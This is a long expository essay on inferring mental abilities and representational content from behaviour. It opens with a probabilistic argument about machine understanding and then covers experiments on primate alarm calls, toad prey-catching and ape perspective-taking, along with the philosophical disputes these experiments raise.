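To avoid seeing minds everywhere, some researchers advise people to ignore a machine's behaviour unless the machine has a feature that makes the behaviour informative. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds this advice in the work of the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for whom the feature is a connection between the machine's symbols and what they refer to. He also finds it in Gary Marcus's work, where the feature is a certain kind of symbolic representation.

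Let H be the hypothesis that a system has some ability, such as understanding language. Let E mean that it passes a behavioural test, and A that it has the relevant feature. The symbol ¬ means "not". Rushing turns the advice into four conditions:

1. P(H | E) = P(H). Passing, on its own, is no evidence of the ability.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). If a system has the feature, passing is evidence of the ability.
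3. P(H | ¬E, ¬A) < P(H | ¬A). If it lacks the feature, failing is evidence against the ability.
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). If it passes, having the feature makes the ability more likely.

He proves that together these imply P(A | ¬E) > P(A | E), so a system that fails is more likely to have the feature than one that passes. A rubbish bin's failure to answer questions would then make it more likely that the bin has symbols connected to the world. An example with 100 systems that pass and 100 that fail shows why:

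| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with the feature | 20 | 60 |
| Of these, systems with the ability | 16 | 36 |
| Systems without the feature | 80 | 40 |
| Of these, systems with the ability | 24 | 4 |
| All systems with the ability | 40 | 40 |

Among systems with the feature, 80 per cent of those that pass have the ability, compared with 60 per cent of those that fail. Among systems without it, 30 per cent of those that pass have the ability, compared with 10 per cent of those that fail. So passing is evidence of the ability in both groups. The first condition requires the overall percentages for passing and failing systems to be equal, which is possible only if a larger share of the failing systems have the feature.

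This result is absurd for anyone who thinks, as these researchers do, that the feature helps to produce the behaviour. Someone could avoid it by holding that a state's reference consists entirely in having the feature, such as the right history. Once we knew that a system had the feature, we would learn nothing more about its reference from a test, so the second condition would be false. But to keep the first condition, they would also have to say that passing the test is no evidence of the feature. That may be true of a chance duplicate of a chick, but it is implausible for ordinary animals, whose histories of learning and selection help to explain why they behave so well.

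Rushing also considers a weaker rule, that passing raises the probability of the ability only slightly. He argues that this usually leads to the same absurd result, unless nearly every system passes. This argument is less convincing. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 systems pass. Of these, 20 have the feature and 19 have the ability, including 18 that have both. Of the 9,000 that fail, 90 have the feature, including all 9 that have the ability. Passing then makes the feature more likely and raises the probability of the ability from 0.28 to 1.9 per cent. That is a rise of less than two percentage points, and nothing absurd follows. But passing also multiplies the odds of the ability by about seven, so the test is informative. The ability remains unlikely because it was so unlikely to begin with. People who distrust behavioural tests may therefore be right to start from low odds, but that does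 not justify ignoring the results.

Rushing proposes considering how different theories explain the behaviour, and letting surprising behaviour count against those theories too. Suppose we are testing a system without the feature, and are 90 per cent confident in a theory on which nothing can have the ability without the feature. On the rival theory, such a system has a 50 per cent chance of having the ability. Systems with the ability pass a test 80 per cent of the time, and systems without it pass 10 per cent of the time. Before any test, the probability that the system has the ability is 5 per cent. If it passes, this rises to about 30 per cent, and our confidence in the rival theory rises from 10 to about 33 per cent. After three independent passes, the rival theory is about 97 per cent likely. However, this calculation assumes that a system without the ability passes only one test in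 ten, which may be the hardest number to justify for an unfamiliar system.

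## What experiments on animal calls show

In the 1960s, Thomas Struhsaker described vervet monkeys in East Africa giving separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler (1980) later played recordings of these calls to wild vervets when no predator was there. If the monkeys still behaved as they would on meeting the predator, they couldn't be reacting to the sight or smell of it.

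Wheeler and Fischer (2012) summarise the textbook account of the results in *Functionally referential signals*. Leopard calls sent listeners into the trees, eagle calls made them look up or run into dense bushes, and snake calls made them stand on their hind legs and scan the ground. Each response suits the way the predator hunts. A tree, for example, is a good refuge from a leopard but dangerous when an eagle is near.

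Most researchers had thought that animal calls only express the caller's internal state. But vervets gave leopards the same call whether or not the threat was urgent, which is hard to explain if the call expresses how frightened the caller is. Young vervets' mistakes also suggest that the calls correspond to kinds of animal. Infants give eagle calls to vultures and even to falling leaves, but not to leopards or warthogs. Seyfarth and his colleagues concluded that the calls could be "rudimentary semantic signals". They also warned that listeners' responses provide only limited support for such an analysis, as Fischer (2016) points out in *Primate vocal production and the riddle of language evolution*.

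In the early 1990s, Marler and others introduced the term "functional reference" for signals that meet two criteria:

- Production: animals give the signal to one class of things, such as eagles, and seldom to anything else.
- Perception: the signal is enough to make listeners respond as they would to that thing, even when the thing is absent and nothing else in the situation points to it.

They called this kind of reference "functional" to stay "neutral about the underlying mental processes". A caller and a listener could meet both criteria even if the caller felt only a certain kind of fear and the listener felt only an urge to climb. A call can therefore be functionally referential without either animal having an inner state that refers to anything.

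### How specific the calls are

Price and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how specific the vervets' calls were, using the original recordings. They analysed the acoustic features of 235 female calls and used a statistical procedure to infer from them whether each caller had met a leopard, an eagle or a snake. The procedure was right for 98.7 per cent of the calls. When the researchers added similar-sounding calls from fights within and between groups, it was right for only 71.4 per cent. It still identified most leopard calls, but it misclassified some calls from fights as eagle or snake calls. Price and colleagues conclude that only the females' leopard call clearly meets the production criterion, though they acknowledge that vervets may hear differences that the measurements missed.

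Fischer, who worked on this analysis, finds it hard to reconcile with the idea that the calls denote objects. A snake and a rival group have little in common as objects, but both might make a vervet feel a mixture of aversion and aggression. Anecdotal reports also describe vervets giving leopard calls when an eagle swooped at them, which would make sense if those calls expressed extreme alarm. But this evidence concerns only what the calls express, and a vervet may have thoughts that it has no call for. For example, a person might shout "Look out!" to warn of either a falling brick or a speeding car, and still be able to tell bricks from cars.

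The listeners' responses also varied more than the textbook account suggests. Scarantino and Clay (2014), in *Contextually variable signals can be functionally referential*, point out that many vervets in the 1980 experiments didn't respond suitably, and that listeners seemed to search for further cues. On hearing leopard calls, monkeys on the ground tended to run up a tree or stand on their hind legs, while those already in a tree tended to climb higher or look up and down. The only response common to all these situations was looking towards the loudspeaker.

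In *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023) tested whether listeners use the situation to interpret an ambiguous call. Male vervets in South Africa bark both at predators on the ground and during fights with neighbouring groups, and Price and colleagues' procedure distinguished these barks only marginally better than chance. Deshpande and colleagues played a male's bark to eight females. Each heard the same recording twice, once when there was no fight and once while her group was fighting its neighbours and she was foraging, resting or grooming at least 30 metres from the front line. During fights, the females spent less time looking towards the loudspeaker and less time scanning their surroundings. Half of them startled at the bark when there was no fight, but none did during a fight. Whether the male had originally barked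 at a predator or at rivals made no detectable difference.

The sound was the same on both occasions, so it alone can't explain why the females responded differently. During a fight, they may have thought the bark was about the neighbours, and otherwise about a possible predator. But none of them ran for a tree or bush on either occasion, so nothing they did was specific to predators. They may instead have found the bark less surprising when other monkeys were already fighting.

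Deshpande once saw a jackal stalk a monkey that was taking no part in a fight between two groups. Monkeys at the front line saw the jackal and gave alarm calls, but those further away hardly reacted. The jackal's target escaped up a tree only because it saw the jackal at the last moment. The monkeys further away were mistaken if they thought the calls were about the fight, but not if they had only become used to the noise.

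### The dispute over functional reference

Wheeler and Fischer want researchers to abandon the concept of functional reference. They argue that few calls meet the production criterion, and that the ones that do aren't much like words. People learn words and choose which to use, whereas monkeys' calls are largely innate. Monkeys have some control over when they call, but Wheeler and Fischer think the animals can't choose which call to give in a particular situation. No known population of vervets, for example, uses the eagle call for leopards.

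Wheeler and Fischer see more similarity to language in what listeners do, particularly when a call has several possible causes. Baboons scream in many kinds of distress. In a playback experiment by Ryne Palombit and colleagues, male baboons responded most strongly when the scream came from a female friend with a dependent infant and they also heard threats from a male who might kill the infant. To respond like this, a male has to combine the scream with what he knows about the female and the other male, which is more than a listener has to do when a call has only one cause.

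Drew Rendall and Michael Owren defend a simpler account of how listeners respond, which doesn't require them to represent anything:

1. An eagle call startles a young vervet because of its harsh sound.
2. The vervet repeatedly sees an eagle soon after hearing the call.
3. The call gradually comes to produce the fear that the eagle produces.
4. The vervet then runs into the bushes when it hears the call, even if it doesn't see an eagle.

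This account fits how young vervets develop. At first they startle at every alarm call, and may run to their mothers or even up a tree when they hear an eagle call. They take several months to learn the adult responses. Wheeler and Fischer think the overall evidence favours the view that listeners get information from calls, especially when their responses depend on context, as the baboons' did. But they acknowledged in 2012 that no experiment had decisively distinguished between the two accounts.

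Scarantino and Clay would keep the concept of functional reference but redefine it. On their account, a signal X functionally refers to Y in a given context if, in that context, X correlates with Y and reliably makes listeners respond in ways that suit Y, even when Y is absent. For example, putty-nosed monkeys give "hack" calls in response to both eagles and falling trees. Listeners look at the sky when they hear hacks alone, but do so less if they have just heard a tree fall. On the new definition, hacks refer to eagles when listeners hear them alone, but not when listeners have just heard a tree fall.

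The condition about responses is there because a vervet's snake call also correlates with the caller's fear, probably more closely than with snakes. Scarantino and Clay say that the call refers to snakes because the monkeys that hear it scan the ground, which is a suitable response to a snake. Like Millikan, they decide what a signal stands for by looking at how its receivers use it.

Wheeler and Fischer (2015), in *The blurred boundaries of functional reference*, reply that this definition covers every animal signal, since researchers can always divide contexts finely enough to find a correlation. They also argue that a suitable response doesn't show that the listener takes the signal to stand for anything. A female túngara frog that hears a male's call behaves in a way that suits meeting a mate, but the call may produce this behaviour through her hormones alone. This objection is strong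 if functional reference is supposed to reveal something about listeners' minds, but it matters less if the aim is only to classify signals by what they do.

They also disagree about male baboons that ignore a scream. Scarantino and Clay suspend judgement about what these males take the scream to stand for, because they accept only responses as evidence. Wheeler and Fischer point out that a male who ignores one female's scream will respond to another's, so he probably understands both screams but isn't interested in protecting the first female's infant. This interpretation seems better. As with Karl and his lions, a baboon's behaviour depends on what it wants as well as what it believes, and its responses to other screams are evidence about both.

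### Chimpanzees that warn each other

In *A case for animal reference*, Palazzolo (2024) thinks that both sides have neglected the caller. When people talk, it is the speaker who refers to something, even if nobody understands her. Palazzolo therefore asks whether animals ever call to direct another's attention to an object.

Her main evidence comes from experiments by Catherine Crockford and colleagues, published in 2012 and 2017. They put a model of a viper on a path that wild chimpanzees in Uganda were likely to take. Chimpanzees give soft calls, known as alert hoos, to threats they don't consider very dangerous. Those that found the model were more likely to give these calls if their companions seemed not to know about it. A companion counted as knowing if it had seen the snake, heard an alert hoo or given one itself. The callers also looked back and forth between the snake and their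 companions. They stopped calling once a companion had seen the snake, but not if the companion moved away without seeing it. The animals' distance from the snake and the number of companions at risk made no apparent difference.

These results count strongly against the idea that alert hoos merely express fear, because a chimpanzee should be about equally frightened whether or not its companion has seen the snake. The results are weaker evidence that the callers were thinking about what their companions knew. A companion's knowledge was always correlated with something the caller might have observed, such as where the companion had looked or which call it had just given. The caller could therefore have followed a rule about its companion's behaviour, a difficulty Andrews calls the logical problem.

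But even this simpler explanation seems to require some inner state about the snake, or at least about its location. A chimpanzee that keeps calling until its companion has looked at the snake has to keep track of where the snake is, whether or not it understands what its companion knows. The snake was a model, so if the callers thought a real snake was there, they were wrong.

### One set of titi monkey calls, four readings

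Black-fronted titi monkeys have two soft alarm calls, known as A and B. The monkeys give these calls singly or in sequences that can last two hours. Cäsar and colleagues originally concluded that A means "aerial predator", that B means "terrestrial predator", and that the pattern of calls conveys where the predator is. For example, they reported that monkeys give one A-call followed by B-calls when a predator that normally hunts on the ground is in the canopy.

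Schlenker and colleagues reinterpreted the same recordings. They took A to mean a serious threat that is not on the ground, and B to mean any noteworthy event. On their account, callers use A, the more specific call, whenever it applies, so a listener who hears B can infer that there is no such threat. Commier and Berthet later removed "not on the ground" from the meaning of A, because all serious threats to titi monkeys come from above the ground. Berthet, Mesbahi and Leroux (2026), in *The As and Bs of titi monkey linguistics*, propose that the calls express only how aroused the caller is.

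| Reading | A-call | B-call | Why a caller might give one A-call and then B-calls to a cat in a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator type | Aerial predator | Terrestrial predator | This pattern means "terrestrial predator in the canopy" |
| Serious non-ground alert | Serious threat that is not on the ground | Noteworthy event | A cat relies on ambush, so it is less dangerous once the monkeys have spotted it |
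| Serious alert | Serious threat | Noteworthy event | As above |
| Arousal | The caller is highly aroused | The caller is less aroused | The cat startles the caller, who then calms down |

Berthet and colleagues compare these readings with newer recordings from six wild groups. Researchers had shown the monkeys stuffed predators in the canopy and on the ground: a caracara (a bird of prey), an oncilla (a small cat), and a tayra (a weasel-like carnivore). They had also played caracara and ocelot (another cat) sounds through a loudspeaker.

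The results don't fit the original reading well. If A meant "aerial predator", monkeys shouldn't give A-calls to an ocelot, but an A-call came first in five of the twelve trials with ocelot sounds. A B-call came first in three, and the monkeys stayed silent in the other four. They also give B-calls when they meet a deer or move towards the ground to feed. The order of calls didn't reliably show where the predator was either. Only two of the twelve sequences for an oncilla or tayra in the canopy began with one A-call and continued with B-calls, compared with one of the twelve for these animals on the ground.

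The two "alert" readings are more plausible, because a monkey that hears an unfamiliar sound from an unseen animal may well consider it a serious threat. Berthet and colleagues prefer the arousal reading because the calls varied widely even for the same predator. In 59 trials, the first 30 calls formed 40 different sequences. Arousal differs between individuals and can change from moment to moment, so it could explain this variety. When a sequence contained both calls, the A-calls usually came earlier (in 12 of 18 sequences), as they would if the callers gradually calmed down.

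The arousal reading fits the recordings well partly because nobody measured the monkeys' arousal. To explain A-calls that appeared late in a sequence, Berthet and colleagues suggest that another monkey had just noticed the predator, or that something unrecorded had alarmed the caller again. Suggestions like these could explain almost any sequence. A supporter of the "serious alert" reading could do the same by supposing that the monkeys kept changing their minds about how serious the threat was.

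Berthet and colleagues say that their hypothesis still needs testing, and suggest recording callers' heart rate or the temperature of the skin on their noses. These measurements might not show whether the calls express arousal or A means "serious alert", because a monkey that judges a threat serious will usually be aroused. Researchers would also need to find something that excites the monkeys as much as a raptor does without threatening them. It should produce A-calls if the calls express arousal, but not if A means "serious alert".

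Listeners seem to learn something about the predator from the calls. When researchers played recorded sequences, monkeys looked up more if the original caller had seen a raptor or a predator in the canopy. The more pairs of consecutive B-calls a sequence contained, the less they looked up and the more they looked towards the loudspeaker.

If the calls express only arousal, listeners have to work out for themselves what is happening. Berthet and colleagues suggest that a listener infers from A-calls that the caller is highly aroused, and looks up because it knows that raptors are the most dangerous predators and usually attack from above. If the caller then switches to repeated B-calls, the listener can infer that the danger has eased and look towards the caller to find out more. People make a similar inference when they hear a friend cry out in the kitchen and think that she has burnt herself,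 although the cry doesn't mean "I have burnt myself".

The listener's state could therefore be about a raptor even if the call isn't. But the direction of the monkeys' gaze doesn't show whether they made an inference, because they would also look up if they had merely learned that A-calls often go with something overhead. The calls don't show what the caller's state is about either. A monkey has to detect a raptor before the raptor can arouse it, and the state involved in detecting it might be about raptors even if the monkey has no call that means "raptor".

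### Looking for a representation behind the response

Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999) tested whether wild Diana monkeys respond only to the sound of a call. As Lahiff, Clay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls...*, the researchers played the monkeys one sound, waited five minutes, and then played a predator's call, such as a leopard's growl. Monkeys that had already heard a growl responded weakly to the second one. They also responded weakly if they had first heard a male Diana monkey's leopard alarm, which sounds quite different from a growl. But they responded strongly to the growl if they had first heard a male's eagle alarm.

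This is good evidence that the monkeys weren't responding only to acoustic features, because two very different sounds had the same effect on their later behaviour. The monkeys hadn't grown tired of alarms in general either, or the eagle alarm would have weakened their response too. A natural explanation is that the growl and the leopard alarm both made the monkeys think of a leopard, so the second sound gave them no new information.

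Both sounds might instead produce the same kind of fear, which fades with repetition. Different predators could arouse different kinds of fear. For instance, when Belding's ground squirrels hear recordings of their two alarm calls, their heart rates and stress hormones respond differently to each.

Another experiment, which Zuberbühler published in 2000, makes this explanation less convincing. Guinea fowl give alarm calls to leopards and sometimes to human poachers. According to Scarantino and Clay, Diana monkeys that hear these calls normally respond as if a leopard were present, but respond as if people were present when something has already led them to expect people. A fixed link between the sound and one kind of fear can't explain both responses. Someone who favours conditioning could still say that the signs of people had already aroused a different kind of fear, which the call only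 strengthened.

Suzuki's experiments with Japanese tits concern what a listener is ready to see. These birds have a "jar" call for snakes and a "chicka" call for other predators, such as crows and martens. *Assessment of predation risk through referential communication in incubating birds* describes how females on the nest react to recordings of the two calls. When they hear jar calls, they immediately leave the nestbox and then look at the ground. When they hear chicka calls, most stay in the box and look out of the entrance. Both reactions make sense because a snake can get into the box and eat the female, while crows and martens cannot get in. But a bird with a fixed response to each sound could react the same way.

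In 2018, Suzuki reported an experiment in which wild tits heard a call and then saw a stick moved like a snake, either on the ground or along a tree trunk. The birds approached the stick after jar calls, but not after chicka calls or the calls that tits use to gather others. When the stick merely swung, they didn't approach it even after jar calls. Greater alertness or curiosity alone can't explain this, because the birds should then have approached the swinging stick too. Looking at the ground can't explain the results either, because the birds also approached the stick when it moved along a trunk.

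Suzuki concludes that jar calls evoke a visual image of a snake, which the birds use in their search. A simpler possibility is that, for a short while after a jar call, tits approach anything long that moves like a snake. A bird that did this would pass every part of the experiment without forming an image. But the call would still have to put the bird in a state that prepares it for something it hasn't yet seen, which is part of what an expectation of a snake would do. Researchers could test whether the state does more, for example by checking whether the call also makes the bird more responsive to a snake's smell or shed skin, as an expectation of a snake might.

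In a similar study, Sato and colleagues (2022) found that chimpanzees looked more at videos of snakes while hearing other chimpanzees' alarm calls, but not while hearing screams. Screaming chimpanzees are also highly aroused, so the listeners weren't simply linking snakes with any agitated voice. But the snake was on the screen while the call was playing, so the call may only have drawn their attention to the most relevant thing in view. The experiment doesn't show that they would have thought of a snake without seeing one.

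Lahiff and colleagues avoided this problem by working with Kanzi, a bonobo who had used symbols called lexigrams to communicate with people for four decades. In each trial, he heard an alarm call and then chose one of three lexigrams on a touchscreen. Half of the 48 calls came from members of his group and half from wild bonobos he had never met. He heard each call twice, once with "scare" among the options and once with "snake". The two wrong options were words such as "balloon", "key" or "tickle". Kanzi got no reward or feedback for these choices, so he couldn't learn the right answers during the test.

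He would have been right about 16 times out of 48 by guessing. He chose "scare" in 46 of 48 trials and "snake" in 29 of 48, both well above chance. He was faster with "scare", typically taking 1.5 seconds, against 2.3 for "snake". He did much worse with 48 calls that bonobos had made while finding or eating food. He chose "food" in 13 trials, no better than guessing, and "surprise", which he and his carers used for happy events, in only 7. Neither playing three food calls in a row nor replacing the lexigrams with photographs helped.

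Kanzi probably didn't just pick whichever symbol he had practised recently, because the researchers had given him extra practice with all four target words and he still failed with food calls. His success with alarm calls also can't be a fixed response to their sound, since bonobos have no natural tendency to touch a particular symbol when they hear an alarm. Something the call produced in him must have guided his choice.

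Lahiff and colleagues conclude that alarm calls made Kanzi think both of the caller's fear and of a threatening object. The evidence that he thought of an object is much weaker, because they deliberately excluded anything that frightened him from the wrong options. If a call made Kanzi think only that something frightening was happening, or simply made him afraid, "snake" would still have been the best of the three options. His choices are therefore only weak evidence that he thought of snakes rather than having a more general sense of danger.

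The origins of the calls make the more general explanation more likely. Kanzi's own group had called mostly at things such as fireworks and thunder, and a snake prompted at most one of their 24 calls. Yet Kanzi chose "snake" for 16 of them, and for only 13 of the 24 wild calls, many of which may have been about snakes. If his group's calls did make him think of snakes, he was almost always wrong about their cause.

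A better test would let Kanzi, or another ape with similar training, hear calls with known causes and then choose between "snake" and another frightening option, such as "thunder". Choosing "snake" for snake calls and "thunder" for storm calls would be good evidence of thoughts about particular threats. But Lahiff and colleagues doubt that bonobos have distinct calls for different threats. If bonobos don't, Kanzi could learn from a call only that something frightening was near, and he would have to guess whether it was a snake.

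## Whether experiments can tell what a state is about

Kanzi's choices left it unclear whether an alarm call made him think of a snake or only of something frightening. Even when we are confident that an animal's state refers to something, it can be hard to say what. When a toad snaps at a worm, light from the worm reaches the toad's retina, and its brain enters a state that triggers the snap. That state could be about the worm, the shape and movement by which the toad recognises it, or the pattern of light on the retina. Outside a laboratory these nearly always occur together, so researchers have to separate them in experiments.

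### Frogs, toads and strips of cardboard

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues described recordings from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve. They looked for the stimulus that made a fibre fire most, then varied the conditions to find out which aspect of it mattered. They found four types of fibre, which mostly responded to local patterns of light and dark rather than to brightness itself. One type fired most when a small dark object entered its part of the visual field, stopped, and then moved about intermittently. Changing the lighting or moving a picture of grass and flowers behind the object made no difference. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They also noted that a frog will starve surrounded by food if none of it moves.

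Jörg-Peter Ewert began similar work with common toads in the 1960s, moving cardboard shapes around a toad and counting how often it turned towards them. According to Valdez and Nishikawa's (1997) summary of his findings, toads try to feed more often on a bar that moves lengthwise, like a worm, than on one that moves at right angles to its length, which the toads take to be a threat. The preference holds at different speeds and in different directions. A bar that travels upright looks a little like a snake with its head raised. The encyclopedia article *Vision in toads* says that toads defend themselves against a dummy snake made of thin tubing as they do against a real one.

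These results rule out some candidates. The frog's state is probably not about flies in particular, since frogs leap at almost anything of the right size that moves in the right way. It isn't about brightness either. But it could still be about food, small moving things of a certain shape, or a pattern of light, and the animal would be mistaken in different cases depending on which it is. Suppose an experimenter makes a toad snap in three ways: with a cardboard strip, with a strip-shaped image on a screen, and with an electrode that puts its brain directly into the same state.

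| What the state is about | Cardboard strip | Image on a screen | Electrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| A small thing moving along its length | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| A pattern of light on the retina | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| Anything that sets off the state | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The toad snaps every time, so its snapping doesn't show which row is right.

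The last row is the disjunction problem again. Each new way of fooling the toad adds to what the state is about, so its content becomes "food or strip or image or electrode", and no experiment could show that the toad had made an error. To avoid this, a theory has to explain why worms are part of the content while strips cause mistakes. Being the usual cause isn't enough, because in Ewert's laboratory strips set off the state more often than worms did.

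### Three verdicts on the same snap

In *A Theory of Content* (1990), Jerry Fodor applied his test of which causes depend on which to the frog. If small dark moving things stopped making the frog snap, flies would stop making it snap too, because the frog picks out flies only by their size, darkness and movement. But if all flies turned white and the frog ignored them, dark pellets would still make it snap. So the state is about small dark moving things, and a frog that swallows a pellet hasn't made a mistake.

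Experimenters can come close to testing this by offering frogs motionless flies and moving pellets. But small dark things make the frog snap only because of the patterns they cast on its retina, so by the same reasoning the frog's state seems to be about those patterns. Fodor answered this problem for human thoughts by arguing that cows can make us think of cows through an open-ended variety of stimulation, with no fixed list of patterns. His answer is less convincing for a frog, because the list of patterns that make it snap may be quite short.

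Ruth Millikan, by contrast, takes the state to be about food. On her view, the discovery that frogs snap at pellets shows only how easily they go wrong. Fodor objected that natural selection doesn't favour one content over the other. Nearly all small dark moving things were food where frogs evolved, so a frog got just as many meals whichever it was snapping at. Millikan can reply, as Shea does, that the habit lasted because the meals were nourishing, not because they were dark. This is a good reply, but it relies on facts about digestion and ancestry that nobody could learn by watching a frog snap.

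Karen Neander appeals to the function of the toad's visual system and reaches a verdict close to Fodor's, but her account still allows the toad to be wrong. Ewert found that when he damaged a brain region that normally inhibits prey-catching, toads snapped at bars moving the wrong way and even at large objects. On Neander's account, these toads misrepresent what is in front of them, while a healthy toad that snaps at a cardboard worm does not. On Millikan's account, both toads are wrong, because neither is about to get food.

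All three philosophers can accept every one of Ewert's observations. They disagree about what should determine the content of the frog's state: what triggers it, what the frog eats, or the function of the frog's visual cells. Another experiment that fools a toad would not settle that disagreement.

### An ape that follows a rival's gaze

Experiments on whether apes know what others see face a similar difficulty, the "logical problem" mentioned earlier. A low-ranking chimpanzee that leaves a banana alone when a dominant chimpanzee is watching may have a state about what the dominant sees, or only about whether a straight, unobstructed line runs from the dominant's eyes to the banana.

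Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, propose that chimpanzees sort behaviour into abstract kinds and learn what tends to follow each kind. A chimpanzee that sees another with pursed lips and bristling hair may recognise a threat display and expect a charge, without any thought about what the other animal feels. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, sets out a recipe from the philosopher Robert Lurz that produces a rival explanation of this sort for almost any experiment:

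1. Start with the hypothesis that the chimpanzee predicts what its rival will do by attributing a mental state to it, such as seeing the banana.
2. Identify the observable cue that would lead the chimpanzee to attribute this state, such as an unobstructed line from the rival's eyes to the banana.
3. Remove the mental state, and suppose that the chimpanzee goes straight from the cue to the prediction.

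Both hypotheses now predict the same behaviour. Povinelli and his colleagues have used this problem to criticise research on what apes know about minds. More experiments of the same kind won't solve it, because a chimpanzee can find out what another sees only through some observable cue. Povinelli and Vonk suggested an experiment they thought would do better, but Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that their criticism applies to it too.

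### The goggles test

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, proposed giving the animal private experience that it could use to work out what someone else sees. Her design is as follows:

1. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. It can see through one pair but not the other. From the outside, only the rims look different, and the chimpanzee never sees anyone else wearing them.
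2. The chimpanzee then watches two trainers. One leaves the room while a third person hides food in one of four containers. Each trainer then points to a container, and the chimpanzee gets a reward for choosing the one indicated by the trainer who stayed.
3. In occasional test trials, both trainers stay but put on goggles, one wearing the see-through pair and the other the opaque pair. The chimpanzee's rewards in these trials don't depend on whose advice it takes.

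If the chimpanzee prefers the advice of the trainer in the see-through goggles, it can't be relying on how people in red- or blue-rimmed goggles usually behave, because it has never seen anyone wear them before. It must be using what it learned by wearing the goggles itself.

Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, tried two versions of this idea at a chimpanzee sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, 25 chimpanzees looked at toys and fruit through a mask that was opaque on one day and see-through on another. An experimenter then held a similar mask in front of her face and turned towards one of two cameras. If the chimpanzees knew when she couldn't see, they should have looked where she was facing less often after experiencing the opaque mask. But they looked at that camera in about 60 per cent of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. Eighteen-month-old children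 did better in a similar study with blindfolds. Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow gaze too automatically for this test to show what they know.

In the second version, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from either of two boxes while an experimenter sat opposite. If she saw a hand in a box, she pulled the food away. One box had an opaque lid, and the other had a fly-screen lid that the chimpanzees had seen through while the lid was open. Both lids looked opaque to the chimpanzees when closed, but the experimenter could still see through the screen. The chimpanzees chose the opaque box in about 56 per cent of trials, and showed no such preference when the experimenter had left the room.

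The difference between these conditions is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.01), but it is small. Each chimpanzee had 24 trials with the screen, so on average it made only one or two more good choices than it would have by guessing. Only 10 of the 18 chose the opaque box more than half the time. They did no better when the second lid was plainly transparent, which suggests that the whole task was hard for them, not just the part that required them to use their own experience.

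Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, investigated a similar question with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. First, 23 of the apes experienced an opaque cloth barrier, and 24 experienced one that they could see through from close up. The two barriers looked the same from further away. The next day, all the apes watched the same video, in which a man saw someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes. The man then went behind the barrier, and the costumed character moved the object to the other box before taking it away. When the man came back, he reached towards a point midway between the boxes for six seconds.

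If the apes thought the man had seen nothing from behind the barrier, they should have expected him to try the original box. The researchers measured this by tracking the apes' eyes and calculating

score = (T − D) / (T + D),

where T is the time an ape spent looking at the original box and D the time it spent looking at the other. An ape that looked at them for 2 seconds and 1 second would score 1/3, and one with no preference would score 0. The apes that had experienced the opaque barrier looked significantly longer at the original box (P = 0.019), while the others showed no clear preference (P = 0.42). The two groups also differed significantly from each other (P = 0.033).

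These figures come from only 30 apes, because the other 17 didn't look at either box during the reach. The groups did not differ in which box the apes looked at first. Kano and colleagues point out that total looking time has also given more consistent results than first looks in studies of people, but the evidence would be stronger if both measures agreed. Other species may not have the ability. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result from the same kind of test.

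### A richer rule still fits

Even a perfect score on a goggles test wouldn't satisfy every sceptic. The apes could have learned from their own experience that one barrier blocks a line of sight and the other doesn't, then applied the rule that people look for an object where they last had a clear line of sight to it. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that this rule fits their results. Karg and colleagues quote a related objection from the psychologist Gergely Csibra, who suggested in 1998 that an ape might understand even its own seeing only as a physical relation between its eyes and an object. It could then project its experience onto others without thinking about minds.

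If the results hold up, however, the experiments do rule out that the apes' states were just about the direction of a head or the position of an obstacle. When the apes made their choices or watched the video, nothing they could see distinguished a see-through barrier from an opaque one except, in some cases, an arbitrary marking or the barrier's position. Any rule they used therefore had to include a hidden property of the barrier, which they had discovered for themselves and then applied to someone else.

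Lurz tried to go further with an experiment that separates having a clear line of sight to an object from how the object looks. A low-ranking chimpanzee first learns that a dominant one takes yellow bananas and ignores fake orange ones. Then, while alone, it learns that a red transparent screen makes yellow toys look orange. In the test, the red screen stands between the dominant and a real yellow banana. The dominant has a clear line of sight to the banana, so a subordinate that considers only lines of sight should leave it alone. A subordinate that understands that the banana looks orange to the dominant should take it.

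Buckner shows that a more elaborate rule could still explain the behaviour. The chimpanzee may have noticed that yellow things behind a red screen seem to offer the same opportunities for action as orange things, and so expect other animals to treat the two alike. It would then take the banana without attributing any experience to the dominant animal. Extra controls can't rule out this explanation, because anyone who sees how a thing looks through the screen also sees what it seems possible to do with it.

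### The general problem behind the logical problem

Buckner concludes that the logical problem is a special case of the problem of distal content, which is to explain how a state can be about a thing in the world rather than the evidence by which the animal detects it. He uses our own thought about cows as an example. If we recognise cows by their appearance, mooing and the smell of manure, our thought "cow" correlates more closely with this combination than with cows, because someone could fool us with a suitably shaped horse, a cow costume, a loudspeaker and some manure. A sceptic could say that we only ever think about cow-like looks, sounds and smells, and every experiment on us would fit that claim.

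Sceptics who doubt that apes represent seeing, but accept that human thoughts refer to cows, have to explain why our thoughts can be about more than the evidence that prompts them and the apes' states can't. According to Buckner, neither these sceptics nor the researchers who credit apes with knowing what others see have explained this clearly enough. Povinelli and his colleague Derek Penn would accept the ability to group together situations that look different but share an underlying relation. Lurz requires an understanding that appearances can differ from reality. An ape could pass one test and fail the other, and the two sides would still disagree about whether it represents seeing. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) similarly object that the usual standard, testing whether an animal understands false beliefs, concerns something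 more advanced than seeing.

Buckner suggests that researchers either describe the animals' abilities with more precise models and stop arguing about what the states represent, or say explicitly which theory of representation they are using.

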